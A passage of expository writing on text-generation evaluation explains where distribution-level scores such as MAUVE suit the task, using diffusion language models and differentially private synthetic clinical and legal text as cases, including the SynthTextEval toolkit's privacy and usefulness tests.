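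### Where distribution-level scores are a good fit

The objections to human-likeness as a goal are weaker when a system is meant to reproduce a collection of texts. Two current uses of MAUVE involve such systems.

The first is the development of diffusion language models. Researchers typically train such a model on a collection of web pages or news sentences, let it write without a prompt, and compare the results with texts from the same collection. The model is trained to imitate that collection, so the collection is the right reference. Since there is no prompt, the evaluation doesn't need to check whether the output follows one.

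These models also make a characteristic error that comparing distributions can detect. They fill in several words at once, so they often choose each word independently of the others. If a collection mentions San Francisco and Los Angeles equally often, a model that picks the two words independently will write "San Francisco", "Los Angeles", "San Angeles" and "Los Francisco" a quarter of the time each. Half the names are wrong even though every word has the right frequency. With each name as a category, MAUVE would be 0.28.

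*Gumbel Distillation* (Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this problem by training a diffusion model to imitate a model that writes one word at a time. The diffusion model also receives the random numbers behind the other model's word choices, which help it pick words that belong together. The stated aim is to match the other model's distribution, so a distribution-level score directly tests whether the method succeeds. Reading the output is still necessary, since MDLM scored high but did poorly with readers.

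The second use is *synthetic text* that stands in for private documents. A hospital may be unable to share its clinical notes, but it could share invented notes with the same overall patterns. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to do this with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the result would be roughly the same with or without any one person's data. It defines the goal as preserving the overall trends of the source data while protecting the individuals in it.

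If real patient notes are full of abbreviations and half-finished sentences, the synthetic notes should be too, because a program developed on cleaner notes may fail on real ones. Rare diagnoses should also appear about as often as they do in the hospital's records. Matching individual references would be harmful, since the highest-scoring output would be a copy of a real patient's note.

MAUVE has a similar weakness at the level of the collection, because a system that copied every private document would score 1, so it has to be one of several tests. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that computes MAUVE alongside measures of privacy, usefulness and fairness. The toolkit tests privacy by planting artificial phrases in the training data, checking how likely the model is to reproduce them, and counting how often real names and other personal details reappear.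 It tests usefulness by training a program on the synthetic text and evaluating it on real text.

Ramesh and colleagues tried the toolkit on European court cases and clinical notes. Synthetic text made without differential privacy was better and more useful than text made with it, but protected privacy less well. A developer who looked only at MAUVE would tend to choose the version that leaks more private information.
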